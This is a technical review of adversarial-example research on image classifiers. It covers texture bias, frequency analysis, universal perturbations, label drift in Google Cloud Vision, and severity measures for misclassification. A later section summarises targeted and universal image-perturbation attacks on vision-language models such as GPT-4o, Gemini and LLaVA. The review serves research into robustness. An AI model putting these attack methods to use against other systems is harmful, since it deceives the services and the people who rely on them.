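A first place counts as 1, a second place as 0.5 and a hundredth place as 0.01. Texture preference is texture sensitivity divided by the sum of texture and shape sensitivity. For a standard ResNet-50 it was 0.49, close to an even balance between the two, compared with 0.77 on the cue-conflict images.

Kim and colleagues used human judgement to select ten texture-dominant classes, including brain coral. They define texture as a pattern that repeats within patches of various sizes. They didn't choose brain coral for its role in attacks, so their selection is an independent reason to call it texture-like. On average, convolutional networks correctly labelled 63 percent of the pure texture images and 46 percent of the pure shapes.

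The explanation for brain coral requires only that a network can assign an image full of ridges to that class, which is a weaker claim than either side of this dispute makes. A network could do so even if it identified cats mostly by their ears. It also matters little whether a short curved ridge counts as "texture" or "local shape", because a perturbation can repeat it across the image either way.

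### Coarse and fine changes

"Fine texture" can suggest that perturbations work through the smallest details. Spatial frequency makes the question of scale more precise. It is the number of times a pattern goes from light to dark and back over a given distance:

wavelength in pixels = image width / number of cycles across the image

In an image 224 pixels wide, broad bands that repeat every 56 pixels have 4 cycles, ridges that repeat every 16 pixels have 14, and the finest possible stripes, one pixel light and one pixel dark, have 112. Any image is a sum of such waves with different directions and strengths. Photographs consist mostly of low frequencies because neighbouring pixels tend to be similar. White noise, by contrast, has about the same strength at every frequency.

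In *Empirical Perturbation Analysis of Two Adversarial Attacks*, Chitic, Topal and Leprévost (2022) compared a gradient attack, I-FGSM, with an evolutionary attack that used only the network's output. The evolutionary attack started with 40 copies of a photograph, changed random pixels, and kept and recombined the copies with the highest probability for the target class, over up to 103,000 rounds.

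Both attacks were targeted and image-specific, with a perturbation budget of 8 out of 255. They had to make a network classify an acorn as a rhinoceros beetle, for instance, or a brown bear as a pirate ship, with a probability above 0.999. Chitic and colleagues analysed 437 images from each attack, made against ten convolutional networks.

The gradient attack mainly changed low frequencies, while the evolutionary attack's changes were close to white noise. Chitic and colleagues then filtered the finished images, removing one band of frequencies at a time. For both attacks, removing low frequencies reduced the target class's probability more than removing high ones. The gradient attack could succeed with only the lower part of the spectrum, but the evolutionary attack needed almost all of it.

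A perturbation therefore need not look like a texture to work, and the gradient attack's structure is coarser than the grain visible in a magnified perturbation. Relative to the photographs, though, both attacks altered the high frequencies more than the low ones, because photographs contain so little high-frequency content.

### Evidence from single patches

To test how the effect builds up, Chitic and colleagues also replaced one square of the original photograph at a time with the same square from the attacked version. Almost every replacement raised the target class's probability and lowered the original class's. No single square changed the label to the target, even when it covered a quarter of the image.

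They then cut the attacked images into squares and shuffled them. If the classifier only summed local evidence, the order of the squares would hardly affect its prediction.

| Square size (pixels) | Originals still correct (%) | Gradient attack: target label (%) | Evolutionary attack: target label (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 18.0 | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| 56 | 67.6 | 14.1 | 0.4 |
| 112 | 88.4 | 41.8 | 4.5 |

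Before shuffling, every attacked image received the target label. Rearranging each image's four quarters removed that label from more than half of the gradient attack's images and nearly all of the evolutionary attack's. The same shuffling affected the classification of the original photographs much less. Image-specific perturbations therefore depend heavily on where their parts lie relative to the photograph or to one another, and the sum over patches leaves out this information.

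Chitic and colleagues looked at the layer just before the logits to see what the attacks changed inside the networks. Each unit in that layer has a positive or negative weight for every class, so its activation counts for or against that class. The table gives the average change in activation for two of the networks, with the evolutionary attack first in each pair.

| Units | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 |
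|---|---|---|
| For the target class | +0.30 / +0.32 | +0.29 / +0.35 |
| Against the target class | −0.04 / −0.05 | −0.14 / −0.17 |
| For the original class | −0.02 / −0.05 | −0.14 / −0.16 |
| Against the original class | +0.17 / +0.20 | +0.20 / +0.23 |

On ResNet-50, both attacks left the evidence for the original class nearly intact but added evidence for the target and against the original. The gradient attack usually added slightly more of both. On VGG-16, the attacks also weakened the evidence for the original class. The universal perturbations that Zhang and colleagues studied went further, replacing much of the photograph's influence in VGG-16's deep layers.

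Neither attack activated every unit that could have helped. On ResNet-50, about three quarters of the units for the target class became more active, while on VGG-16 more than half didn't change.

Chitic and colleagues tested whether the attacks worked by adding the target's texture to the photograph. They used BagNet-17 as a texture detector and gave it images made to fool ResNet-50. The probability it assigned to the original class fell by 0.15 for the evolutionary attack and 0.22 for the gradient attack, but the probability it assigned to the target rose by about 0.001 at most. They concluded that the changes in texture were probably a side effect.

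That conclusion is less secure than it looks, because other networks rarely gave attacked images the target label. BagNet-17 may have failed to do so only because the attacks were tailored to ResNet-50. The experiment also used mostly objects and animals as targets and a new perturbation for each photograph, so it can't rule out a role for texture in universal attacks that get images classified as "brain coral".

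### Moving a perturbation sideways

A universal perturbation has to work on many images, so it can't rely on the position of a particular cat's ear. In *On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations*, Park, Wei and colleagues (2021) tested how this constraint affects the perturbation's structure. They used a ResNet-18 and ten broad classes formed from ImageNet, including birds, felines, trucks and fungi. All the attacks were targeted, so the results apply only indirectly to labels that emerge from untargeted attacks.

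To test whether position mattered, the researchers shifted each perturbation relative to the photograph, wrapping whatever left the frame around to the opposite side. After a shift of more than eight pixels, image-specific perturbations produced the target class only 10 percent of the time, which is the chance level for ten classes. Universal perturbations became less effective but still worked well above chance at many shifts.

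Park and colleagues explain why this should be so. Let T shift a picture to one side, and let T⁻¹ shift it back. A universal perturbation v should work on the shifted photograph T(x) as well as on x. If the network gives much the same answer when the whole picture moves, it should treat T(x) + v like

T⁻¹(T(x) + v) = x + T⁻¹(v)

So the shifted perturbation T⁻¹(v) should also work on the original photograph. The argument holds even if v isn't a repeating texture, although a repeating texture would pass the test easily.

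This also casts doubt on Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues' use of low inner products as evidence that their five perturbations for GoogLeNet were diverse. Park and colleagues found that repeated runs for the same target gave visually similar patterns, and question whether the inner product is the right comparison. For example, if regular stripes are shifted by a quarter of their wavelength, their inner product with the original stripes is zero, although both are plainly the same pattern.

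To test locality, Park and colleagues cut 64 random squares of 80 by 80 pixels from a universal perturbation and tried each one alone. The most effective squares were also the ones in which the researchers could best recognise the target, such as a bird's head. The parts that look like the target are therefore also the parts that influence the network, which is better evidence than noticing a bird somewhere in the pattern. The researchers found no recognisable regions in the image-specific perturbations.

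However, the recognisable parts were often heads and outlines. A universal perturbation can repeat small shapes in several places without becoming a uniform surface like coral. For perturbations with an L-infinity budget, replacing the weak squares with copies of the strongest one reduced the success rate, so even here the squares' effects don't simply add up.

### Predictive but fragile features

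Park and colleagues found that perturbations people can recognise contain less information about their class than those people can't recognise. They used the idea of useful but fragile features from Ilyas and colleagues (2019). A feature is useful if it correlates with the correct label in ordinary photographs, and fragile, or "non-robust", if a small perturbation can reverse that correlation. For example, a faint pattern in the fur might help to identify cats on average, but an attacker could erase it or add it to a photograph of a truck without anyone noticing.

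Ilyas and colleagues tested whether attacks exploit such features by building a training set that looks mislabelled. For each photograph, they chose a random target class, perturbed the image towards it, and labelled the result as that class. For example, a truck with a faint perturbation towards "cat" is labelled "cat". A new network trained on these images can learn to predict the labels only from the perturbations. If it then classifies clean photographs correctly, the perturbations must have contained real information about the classes.

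With image-specific perturbations, Park and colleagues' new network reached 74.5 percent accuracy on clean photographs. With universal perturbations it reached only 23.2 percent, compared with 10 percent for guessing. A check for more robust features leaking into the data suggested that leakage couldn't explain all of the remaining signal.

The researchers also varied the number of photographs that each perturbation had to serve.

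| Photographs per perturbation | Accuracy on clean photographs (%) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 74.5 |
| 2 | 57.1 |
| 16 | 34.3 |
| 256 | 19.1 |

The perturbations became clearly recognisable only with about 64 or more photographs, and by then most of the usable signal was gone. Plausibly, an attack on one photograph can use many weak features that suit that photograph, while a universal attack has to rely on a few that work on almost all of them. That would also help to explain why universal attacks push images into so few classes, though Park and colleagues did not test untargeted universal attacks.

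Fragile features also complicate what "resemblance" means. When Park and colleagues amplified the universal perturbation for "bird", ordinary networks responded more strongly. A network adversarially trained to ignore small changes still didn't respond, even though people could recognise a bird's head in the pattern. For an ordinary network, "looks like brain coral" may therefore mean that the perturbation contains a faint regularity that happened to predict brain coral in the training photographs.

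### What people see

Park and colleagues judged the likeness themselves and knew each target in advance, which makes features such as a bird's head easier to find. People who didn't know the target might not name the same class.

People can recognise some classes from texture alone. In the study by Kim and colleagues, 88 participants classified images from both the old cue-conflict test and the new test. Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 when everyone agrees and 0 when agreement is no better than chance, was 0.80 for the new texture images and 0.29 for the textures in the cue-conflict images. But the new images showed clean textures at full strength, whereas an adversarial perturbation is faint and lies on top of a photograph.

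In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone tested whether people can anticipate a network's mistakes. In the first of eight experiments, participants saw synthetic patterns that a network had confidently labelled as familiar objects. They guessed which of two labels the network had chosen, with the other label taken from a different image in the set. Nearly all participants did better than chance. People still did better than chance in later experiments that offered many more labels or used other kinds of images, including altered digits and patterns that looked like television static.

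Asking people to choose between two labels can make their agreement with the classifier look stronger than it is. Suppose an image has yellow and black stripes and the options are "school bus" and "starfish". Most people would choose the bus because of the colours, but without the labels they might not think of a bus at all and just say "stripes".

Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020) reanalysed the earlier data and ran five new experiments in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* They found that agreement between people and networks was much weaker and more variable than the first results had suggested, and that it depended on the choice of images and answer options. For some ways of generating the images, they found no agreement.

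Most of these images were strange patterns rather than photographs with faint changes. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) tested faint changes in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*. They showed people two perturbed versions of the same photograph and asked, for example, which looked more like a cat. People chose the version that the attacker pushed towards "cat" slightly more often than chance, even when no pixel value changed by more than 2 steps out of 255.

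So human vision is somewhat sensitive to the patterns that mislead networks. But slightly preferring one of two nearly identical photographs is very different from seeing a cat, and it doesn't suggest that someone looking at VGG16's universal perturbation would think of brain coral unprompted.

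## The art, painting, plant and grass labels returned by Google Cloud Vision

Google Cloud Vision, a commercial online image-labelling service, returns several labels per image from an unpublished list, whereas ImageNet classifiers choose one label from a public list. The claim that Cloud Vision tends to label perturbed photographs "art", "painting", "plant" or "grass" rests on one experiment, which Zhao and colleagues presented at a multimedia conference in 2023. An earlier version, Zhao, Dang and Larson's *Evaluating Transfer-based Targeted Adversarial Perturbations against Real-World Computer Vision Systems*, appeared as a technical report in June 2022.

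### Four hundred photographs and three attacks

Zhao and colleagues used the first 400 pictures of a 1,000-picture set from a 2017 competition on adversarial attacks. Each picture comes with its correct ImageNet label and a target label drawn at random. The 400 pictures had 266 different correct labels and 310 different target labels.

The researchers attacked every picture in three ways, with a budget of 16 out of 255. They computed each perturbation on four ImageNet networks together (ResNet-50, DenseNet-121, VGG-16 and Inception v3), since a change that fools all four has a better chance of fooling Google's. The attacks differ in what they optimise. If t is the target class, two of them are

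CE: make −log p(t) as small as possible

Logit: make z(t) as large as possible

CE can succeed partly by lowering the logits of the other classes, because that also raises p(t). Logit only adds evidence for the target. The third attack, Po+Trip, uses a different measure of distance to the target, plus a term that moves the prediction away from the correct class.

All three attacks ran for 300 steps, randomly resizing and shifting the picture so that the perturbation wouldn't depend too closely on the four source networks. Lu, Jia and colleagues (2019) explain in *Enhancing Cross-task Black-Box Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Dispersion Reduction* that the shifting is equivalent to blurring the gradient. Neighbouring pixels therefore tend to change in the same direction, and the perturbation has larger, smoother patches than in a plain gradient attack, which could affect labels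 such as "painting".

Zhao and colleagues tested two functions of Google's service: label detection, which describes the whole picture, and object detection, which detects individual objects. Both return at most ten labels, each with a confidence score of at least 50 percent. The scores for one picture don't add up to 100 percent, so they aren't probabilities. The researchers uploaded the original and the three perturbed versions of each picture and took 3,200 screenshots, on which the one human judge spent about 27 hours.

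### Success by unrelated meaning

Most studies count an attack as successful if the label changes. That rule is unreliable for a service that uses its own set of labels. For a photograph that ImageNet labels "basenji", a breed of dog, Google Cloud Vision may return "dog", which differs from the ImageNet label but is still correct.

Zhao and colleagues therefore judged attacks by the meaning of the returned labels. An untargeted attack succeeded if none of the labels was related to the correct class, and a targeted attack succeeded if at least one was related to the target. Broader categories counted as related, so an untargeted attack on an image of a basenji failed if the labels included "dog".

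| Share of the 400 pictures (%) | Original | CE | Po+Trip | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label detection: nothing related to the correct class | 9.75 | 34.00 | 22.50 | 35.00 |
| Label detection: something related to the target | 0 | 4.50 | 2.25 | 6.25 |
| Object detection: nothing related to the correct class | 31.50 | 53.00 | 51.75 | 62.50 |
| Object detection: something related to the target | 0 | 9.00 | 8.50 | 19.25 |

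Label detection missed the correct class in 39 of the 400 original photographs. The Logit attack raised the number of misses to 140, a net increase of 101, or about a quarter of the set. Only 25 pictures received a label related to their target, even though one such label out of ten was enough to count as a match.

Zhao and colleagues conclude that object detection is much easier to mislead than label detection, but the gap narrows, and for CE reverses, once the misread originals are subtracted. CE raised the share of misread pictures by 21.5 percentage points for object detection and by 24.25 points for label detection.

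Under the rule for untargeted success, the success rate and the drift in labels also measure different things. If Google returned "dog", "snout", "art" and "painting" for a perturbed image of a dog, the attack failed under that rule, but the image still added to the count for "art".

Success rates against Google Cloud Vision vary widely with the attack and the scoring. *StyLess* (2023) counted any change to the top label and reported 75.6 and 85.2 percent for two attacks on 1,000 ImageNet pictures. *Boosting the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks with Reverse Adversarial Perturbation* (2022) counted a targeted attack as successful if the target or something similar appeared among ten labels, which is almost the same rule that Zhao and colleagues used. Two of its attacks succeeded on 46 and 68 percent of 500 pictures, compared with 6.25 percent for Logit in Zhao and colleagues' test. The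 pictures and judges also differed, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that the attacks Zhao and colleagues chose transferred poorly to Google's network. The labels they describe come mostly from targeted attacks that missed their target.

### Fewer different labels

Zhao and colleagues counted the different labels Google Cloud Vision used across all 400 pictures. They noticed the drift because that number fell.

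| | Original | CE | Po+Trip | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label detection: labels per picture | 9.98 | 9.85 | 9.83 | 9.86 |
| Label detection: different labels in total | 1,162 | 730 | 771 | 1,008 |
| Fall from the originals (%) | | 37 | 34 | 13 |
| Object detection: labels per picture | 2.58 | 2.92 | 2.68 | 3.37 |
| Object detection: different labels in total | 161 | 82 | 98 | 83 |
| Fall from the originals (%) | | 49 | 39 | 48 |

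They found the fall somewhat unexpected, because the pictures had more different targets than correct labels. But the number of targets could hardly affect the total, because with label detection even the best attack reached its target for only one picture in sixteen.

The count is also a crude measure of concentration. Each label occurred 3.4 times on average on the original images, compared with 5.4 under CE and only 3.9 under Logit. These increases could mean that a few labels became very common or that many became slightly more common. The dominance ratio would also need adapting. If a service returned ten labels per picture and gave all 400 pictures the label "art", "art" would still make up only a tenth of the labels. The share of pictures labelled "art" would be more informative.

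Google Cloud Vision can return fewer different labels without misclassifying any image. If it labels images of ten dog breeds with "dog" and the name of the breed, it returns eleven different labels. If a perturbation then hides the breed and the service returns "dog" and "mammal" for all ten, only two labels remain, and both are correct. Something like this probably happened under Po+Trip. The service still returned a label related to the correct class for 77.5 percent of the images, but the number of different labels fell by a third.

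Google Cloud Vision also returned few new labels for the perturbed pictures. It returned 1,333 different labels across all four versions, only 171 more than for the originals alone. At least 837 of the 1,008 labels under Logit had therefore also appeared on some unperturbed photograph.

### From the chart to the cause

The evidence for the four labels is a chart of the most frequent labels before and after the Logit attack. Art labels, such as "art" and "painting", and vegetation labels, such as "plant" and "grass", became more frequent in label detection. Zhao and colleagues don't state in the text how many pictures received each label. They charted Logit, which was the most successful attack but reduced the variety of labels least. A chart for CE, which reduced that variety by 37 percent, would have been a better place to look for dominant labels.

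Object detection changed in a different way from the labels. It often found people in the original images and more often found animals in the perturbed versions. If the perturbations simply looked like foliage or brushwork to Google's networks, object detection might also have returned plants or pictures, but labelling and object detection may use different networks and lists of labels.

Zhao and colleagues observed these labels but only inferred their cause, writing cautiously that the perturbations themselves "seem to have led" to the art and vegetation labels. The "brain coral" finding they cite in support came from a different kind of attack. They compared perturbed photographs only with clean ones, and did not test the perturbation on a plain grey background or random noise of the same strength.

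Either control would have been fairly quick to run. Four versions of 400 pictures took 27 hours, so a fifth version would have added about seven. If "art" and "plant" had become just as frequent after the researchers shuffled each perturbation's pixels, the perturbation's pattern couldn't have been the reason for the increase.

"Art", "painting", "plant" and "grass" can't have been targets, because they aren't among ImageNet's 1,000 classes. They come from Google's own vocabulary. As with the "iguana" pattern that became "frog" on CIFAR-10, the label depends on which labels the classifier can choose from.

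Other attacks on the same service led to different labels. *Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (2019) describes an untargeted attack that queried the service repeatedly and kept the changes that lowered the scores of the three original top labels. In the example shown, labels for weapons replaced labels for camera equipment. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (2018) describes a targeted attack that made the service label a photograph of skiers "dog". These are single pictures, and both attacks used Google's results to adjust the perturbations, so they show only that the service doesn't label every perturbed photograph as art or plants.

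### Broad labels when certainty is low

One of Zhao and colleagues' two conjectures is that Google may have designed the service to return particular labels when its certainty is low.

"Art" and "plant" are broad labels, which fits the conjecture that the service returns safer labels when it is uncertain. But a system that did this by generalizing would move from "basenji" to "dog" and then to "animal", which are still correct, whereas "painting" is not a broader category that includes basenjis. The conjecture would therefore require the service to have default labels that it returns regardless of what the picture shows.

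The number of labels is also weak evidence against uncertainty as the explanation. After the Logit attack, label detection still returned an average of 9.86 labels per picture, all with scores of at least 50 percent. An uncertain service might return fewer. But the scores aren't probabilities, so 50 percent may not mean much. The screenshots show the scores, so one could check whether "art" and "plant" tend to score lower than the labels around them.

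### The same service under random noise

*Google's Cloud Vision API Is Not Robust To Noise* (Hosseini, Xiao and Poovendran, 2017), published five years earlier, provides part of the missing control. The researchers added impulse noise, which sets randomly chosen pixel values to 0 or 255, to photographs and recorded the labels Google Cloud Vision returned. They started with 5 percent of the values and added 5 percentage points at a time until none of the labels matched those of the original image. Across 100 ImageNet images, this took 14.25 percent on average and never more than 35 percent.

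They show the labels for four pictures.

| Top label of the original | Noise (%) | Labels shown for the noisy picture |
|---|---|---|
| Teapot | 10 | Biology |
| Property | 15 | Ecosystem |
| Airplane | 20 | Bird |
| Mammal (a gazelle) | 10 | Ecosystem, Leaf, Forest, Flower |

"Leaf", "forest" and "flower" are close to the "plant" and "grass" labels that Zhao and colleagues saw. There was no target, source network or optimised pattern here, so vegetation labels can arise without adversarial structure. Nothing in the four examples relates to art or painting.

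The gazelle is the only picture with full lists of labels and scores. The original image had eight labels, from "mammal" at 92 percent down to "antelope" at 83. The noisy version had four, with "ecosystem" at 84 percent and the others between 57 and 65. Fewer labels and mostly lower scores would fit the low-certainty explanation, although "ecosystem" scored about as high as "antelope" had.

The noise experiment by Hosseini and colleagues is a weak control for the later experiment. Impulse noise at 14.25 percent changes a mid-grey picture by about 48 steps per pixel value (root mean square), while a budget of 16 limits the change to at most 16 steps. Hosseini and colleagues chose which examples to print, and by design every noisy picture they collected had unrelated labels. They report that Gaussian noise gave similar results and that filtering out the noise restored most of the original labels,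 but they don't count how often any label appeared. Google may also have replaced its network between 2017 and 2022.

### Random targets and private training data

Zhao and colleagues used targeted attacks, so the drift might reflect the targets. The attacks could have added some features of the target class without making Google Cloud Vision return its name. In *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet*, Ozbulak, Van Messem and colleagues (2021) count 410 organism classes among ImageNet's 1,000, and 398 of those 410 are animals, so a target drawn at random from the full list is an animal about 40 percent of the time.

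This might help explain the animals in object detection. Under Logit, 77 pictures received an object label related to their target, and about 31 of those targets would be animals if success didn't depend on the class. Few other successes could have gone uncounted, because the scoring rule already treats "animal" as related to a target such as "basenji". But an attack aimed at a dog that yields "cat" would not be counted.

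A gain of 31 animals is modest, and the attack must also have hidden some real animals. The fall in detected people may have moved animals up the ranking as much as this gain did. Co and colleagues had found, with a different detector, that patterned noise mostly hid people. But hiding can't be the only effect here, since the number of detected objects per picture rose from 2.58 to 3.37, an increase of more than 300 over the set.

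The attack's target classes don't directly explain the plant and grass labels well. Only 12 of the organism classes aren't animals, so we would expect about five of the 400 targets to come from them. The targets could still explain the labels indirectly, because photographs of sheepdogs or antelopes often include grass, and the source networks may have learned to use grass as evidence for those animals. A perturbation aimed at a sheepdog class could then contain features of grass.

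The study assigned targets to pictures at random, so its data could test this. If the indirect explanation is right, "grass" should appear more often for pictures with animal targets than for those with targets such as trucks or teapots. If the two groups don't differ, the targets have little effect on how often the label appears.

Zhao and colleagues also conjecture that properties of the training data caused the drift. Google's data are private, so outsiders cannot check for, say, many grainy scans labelled "painting". An indirect test would be to send the same 400 perturbed pictures to several companies' services. If all of them returned art labels, that would suggest the perturbations were the cause, whereas art labels from Google alone would suggest its data or design.

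At budget 16, "painting" may also simply be a fair description of how the perturbed photograph looks. Smooth, irregular patches of false colour over a whole picture can resemble brushwork, and people sometimes see them. In *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026), participants judged about 30 percent of the pictures from one attack with this budget to be perturbed. If Google's network had learned to tell paintings from photographs by their surface, it could return "painting" and "dog" together and be wrong only about the medium.

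### Backgrounds that were there all along

"Plant" and "grass" may sometimes have been correct, because a photograph's official label leaves out whatever else is in the frame. Zhao and colleagues discuss two such pictures. One has the official label "bell cote", a small structure that houses a bell. The labels for the perturbed version fit the sky behind it but have no connection with bells or towers. The other shows an espresso, for which the service returned "tableware", "dishware" and "serviceware", labels that describe the cup but not the coffee.

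The limit of ten labels makes this more likely. Original photographs received 9.98 labels on average, so the list was nearly always full, and any label in eleventh place stayed hidden. Suppose a picture of a dog on a lawn produces ten labels about dogs with scores above 80 percent, and "grass" comes eleventh with 75. If a perturbation pushes three of the dog labels below 75, "grass" enters the list although its score hasn't changed. Over hundreds of pictures, labels for common backgrounds would become more frequent, labels for particular objects would become rarer, and the total variety would fall.

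This explanation accounts for several of the observations, including lists that stayed almost full after the attack. It doesn't account for "art" and "painting", unless many of the photographs contained pictures on walls. The judge could check it by noting, for every perturbed picture labeled "grass" or "plant", whether the original shows any. Another test would be to paint out the main object in a clean photograph and see whether the same labels appear.

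The plant and grass labels may come from real vegetation in the backgrounds, or from how the classifier responds to degraded pictures in general. On present evidence, both explanations are simpler than the idea that the perturbation looks like grass. The art and painting labels seem best explained by a visible change in the picture's surface, but nobody has tested this yet.

### Models that answer in sentences

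Newer vision-language models answer questions about a picture in free text. They aren't limited to a list of labels, so their answers can describe a picture as odd. This makes them good candidates for testing whether something like the "art" labels appears, although free-text answers are harder to count. Huang and colleagues' figures for CLIP don't answer this question, because the user gives CLIP a fixed list to choose from.

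The most useful count is in *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), which examined targeted transfer attacks that had failed on three commercial models and counted the replies with vague descriptions such as "blurry" or "abstract". Its main experiments used pictures from the same competition set as Zhao and colleagues, with the same budget.

| Model | SSA-CWA (%) | AnyAttack (%) | AttackVLM (%) |
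|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 | 75 | 76 | 45 |
| Claude 3.5 | 29 | 13 | 11 |
| GPT-4o | 21 | 13 | 6 |

"Abstract" is close in meaning to "art", and Li and colleagues take such vague replies to mean that the model detects something unusual but can't interpret it consistently. The frequency of these replies differs strikingly between models as well as between attacks. AnyAttack drew them from Gemini nearly six times as often as from GPT-4o. Gemini and Cloud Vision are both Google products, but the experiment doesn't show that they have anything else in common.

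The table has no column for clean pictures. This is a serious gap because the researchers resized their pictures to 224 by 224 pixels, and a model might well describe some pictures that small as blurry even without a perturbation. The "Vague" category also combines remarks about image quality with remarks about style, so the share of replies that mention art or painting is unknown.

Li and colleagues then built an attack that concentrates details of a target image in small regions. At each step, it crops a random part of the picture and makes that part's features more similar to the target's. With a budget of 16, GPT-4o described something similar to the target in 95 percent of cases and Gemini 2.0 in 78 percent, while AttackVLM never exceeded 2 percent on either. So a perturbation of this size doesn't necessarily produce vague answers. Vague answers may be typical of perturbations whose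 content the attacked model can't recognize, which would also fit the low targeted success on Google Cloud Vision. If so, the attack that reached its target in 68 percent of pictures there should have produced fewer "art" labels, since more labels would describe the target.

Individual model replies are consistent with this but are weak evidence. *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* shows one reply in which OpenAI's o3 called a perturbed picture "glitchy". *V-Attack* (2025) reports that when the noise was obvious, GPT-4o sometimes added that the image might be AI-generated, even though the attack had succeeded. *PDA* (2026) reports from examples that undefended models fall back on corrupted local textures or background cues. This would explain both the art and the grass labels, but the paper gives no count of either.

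One result suggests that low certainty doesn't lead different models to the same answer. In *Break the Visual Perception* (2024), researchers gave the same pictures to several vision-language models. The models answered alike for a clean picture, and gave completely unrelated answers for the adversarial version. The perplexity of the answers was also higher for adversarial pictures. Perplexity is

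exp(−average of log p(word))

where p(word) is the probability that the model gave to each word it produced, so a higher value means a less certain answer. If uncertain models shared a default such as "abstract art", their answers should have become more alike. Each model could still have a default of its own, as the ImageNet networks did with white noise.

Much of the other recent work does not measure which labels are returned. *On the Reliability of Vision-Language Models Under Adversarial Frequency-Domain Perturbations* (2025) compares the similarity and length of captions before and after an attack. *Everywhere Attack* (2025) tested 100 pictures on Google Cloud Vision but scored only whether the target appeared in the list of labels.

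A universal perturbation would be the best way to look for dominant answers in these models. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Exploiting Vision Encoder Vulnerabilities for Universal Adversarial Perturbations on Large Vision-Language Models*, computed such perturbations by disrupting the middle layers of the network that processes the picture. On image classification, the perturbations succeeded in 93.6 percent of cases on LLaVA-1.5, 93.7 percent on InstructBLIP and 96.0 percent on Qwen2.5-VL. Those rates are as high as those of the perturbations that made VGG16 label almost everything "brain coral". Counting the nouns in the models' answers to perturbed pictures, and comparing the counts with those for clean and noisy pictures, would show whether free-text answers also have a dominant noun.

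## Attacks whose wrong labels are close to the original class

Labels like "brain coral" and "bubble" come mostly from attacks that use one perturbation for many images. When an attacker computes a new perturbation for each photograph, the wrong label is more often a class that already had a high logit, such as another breed when the photograph shows a dog.

### The nearest boundary

A smallest-change attack looks for the shortest route out of the current class. The best-known example is DeepFool, from the group that discovered universal perturbations. If logits changed in exact proportion to the perturbation, the distance from a photograph labelled y to the boundary with class j would be

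d(j) = [z(y) − z(j)] / s(j)

Here s(j) is how much the gap between the two logits shrinks per unit of perturbation (in L2 norm) in the best direction for class j. The table gives invented numbers for a photograph of a tabby cat.

| Class | Gap to tabby | Gap closed per unit | Distance | Lead over tabby after 12 units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiger cat | 2 | 1 | 2.0 | 10 |
| Lynx | 3 | 2 | 1.5 | 21 |
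| Quilt | 6 | 2 | 3.0 | 18 |
| Brain coral | 12 | 3 | 4.0 | 24 |

The smallest-change attack reaches "lynx" after 1.5 units of change. Tiger cat starts with a smaller logit gap than lynx, but it shares so many features with tabby that most changes raise or lower both logits together. Brain coral's gap closes fastest but is too large at the start for the attack to reach that class first.

An attacker with a budget of 12 units who wants the largest possible lead over tabby would end at "brain coral" rather than lynx. With any budget below 9 units, lynx would still have the largest lead.

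Real boundaries between classes are curved, but DeepFool treats them as flat, takes a step, and repeats if the label hasn't changed. The Carlini-Wagner (CW) attack minimises the size of the perturbation plus a penalty that applies until the label changes. Little in either attack pushes the image much further once it has crossed a boundary.

### How far the original label falls

Mopuri, Shaj and Babu (2020), in *Adversarial Fooling Beyond "Flipping the Label"*, extended the fooling rate to lower ranks:

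FR(K) = share of images whose original label is no longer among the K highest logits

FR(1) is the ordinary fooling rate. An attack that swaps the top two classes on every image has an FR(1) of 100 percent and an FR(2) of zero. The researchers attacked 10,000 correctly classified ImageNet photographs on each of four networks, calculated FR(K) for values of K up to 100, and took the area under the curve. A large area means the original label usually falls far down the network's ranking.

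| Attack | CaffeNet | GoogLeNet | VGG-19 | ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFool and CW (same values for both) | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Universal, original algorithm | 0.33 | 0.28 | 0.40 | 0.32 |
| Universal, computed without photographs | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.29 |
| PGD | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.68 | 0.71 |

DeepFool never pushed the original label below third place, and in almost every case it only swapped the first and second labels. The CW result is less general, because when Mopuri and colleagues raised the attack's learning rate, it did more damage on all their measures, though it also distorted the images more.

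The universal perturbations have smaller areas than PGD, even though they can turn nearly everything into brain coral. This is partly because they change fewer labels, but also because the original label can stay high in the ranking. The area measures what happens to the original label, regardless of where the new one ranked before the attack. If "brain coral" jumps from 800th place to first, "tabby" may drop only to third.

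### Distance in meaning and in appearance

Mopuri and colleagues therefore also measured how different the new label was from the old one. For meaning, they used Wu-Palmer similarity, which depends on where two words sit in WordNet's tree of categories:

Wup(a, b) = 2 · depth(c) / [depth(a) + depth(b)]

where c is the most specific category that contains both. Two dog breeds at depth 12 whose shared category is at depth 11 would score 22/24, or 0.92. A dog at depth 12 and a teapot at depth 8 that share only a category at depth 3 would score 0.30. The researchers counted an error as semantically severe if the similarity was below 0.7.

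For appearance, they compared the network's own weights. In the last layer, each class has a list of weights W that works like a template, and the similarity of classes i and j is the cosine of the angle between their lists:

Vis(i, j) = W(i) · W(j) / (‖W(i)‖ ‖W(j)‖)

An error counted as visually severe if this was below 0.1. No person judged pictures for this measure, so "visual" refers to similarity as computed by the network. The four networks did give closely matching results for which classes were alike.

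On both measures, the universal attacks generally caused severe errors more often than the image-specific ones, and DeepFool and CW caused them least often. Under the original universal algorithm, GoogLeNet's labels for all 50,000 validation images came from only 17 percent of the classes. That algorithm builds its perturbation by adding up DeepFool steps, each of which alone leads to a neighbouring class. The distant labels must therefore arise when the steps accumulate into one perturbation for all images.

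PGD's errors were more severe than DeepFool's. The thresholds for a severe error are strict, though, because about 95 percent of all class pairs fall below them. A beagle mislabelled as a less closely related mammal could easily count as a severe error.

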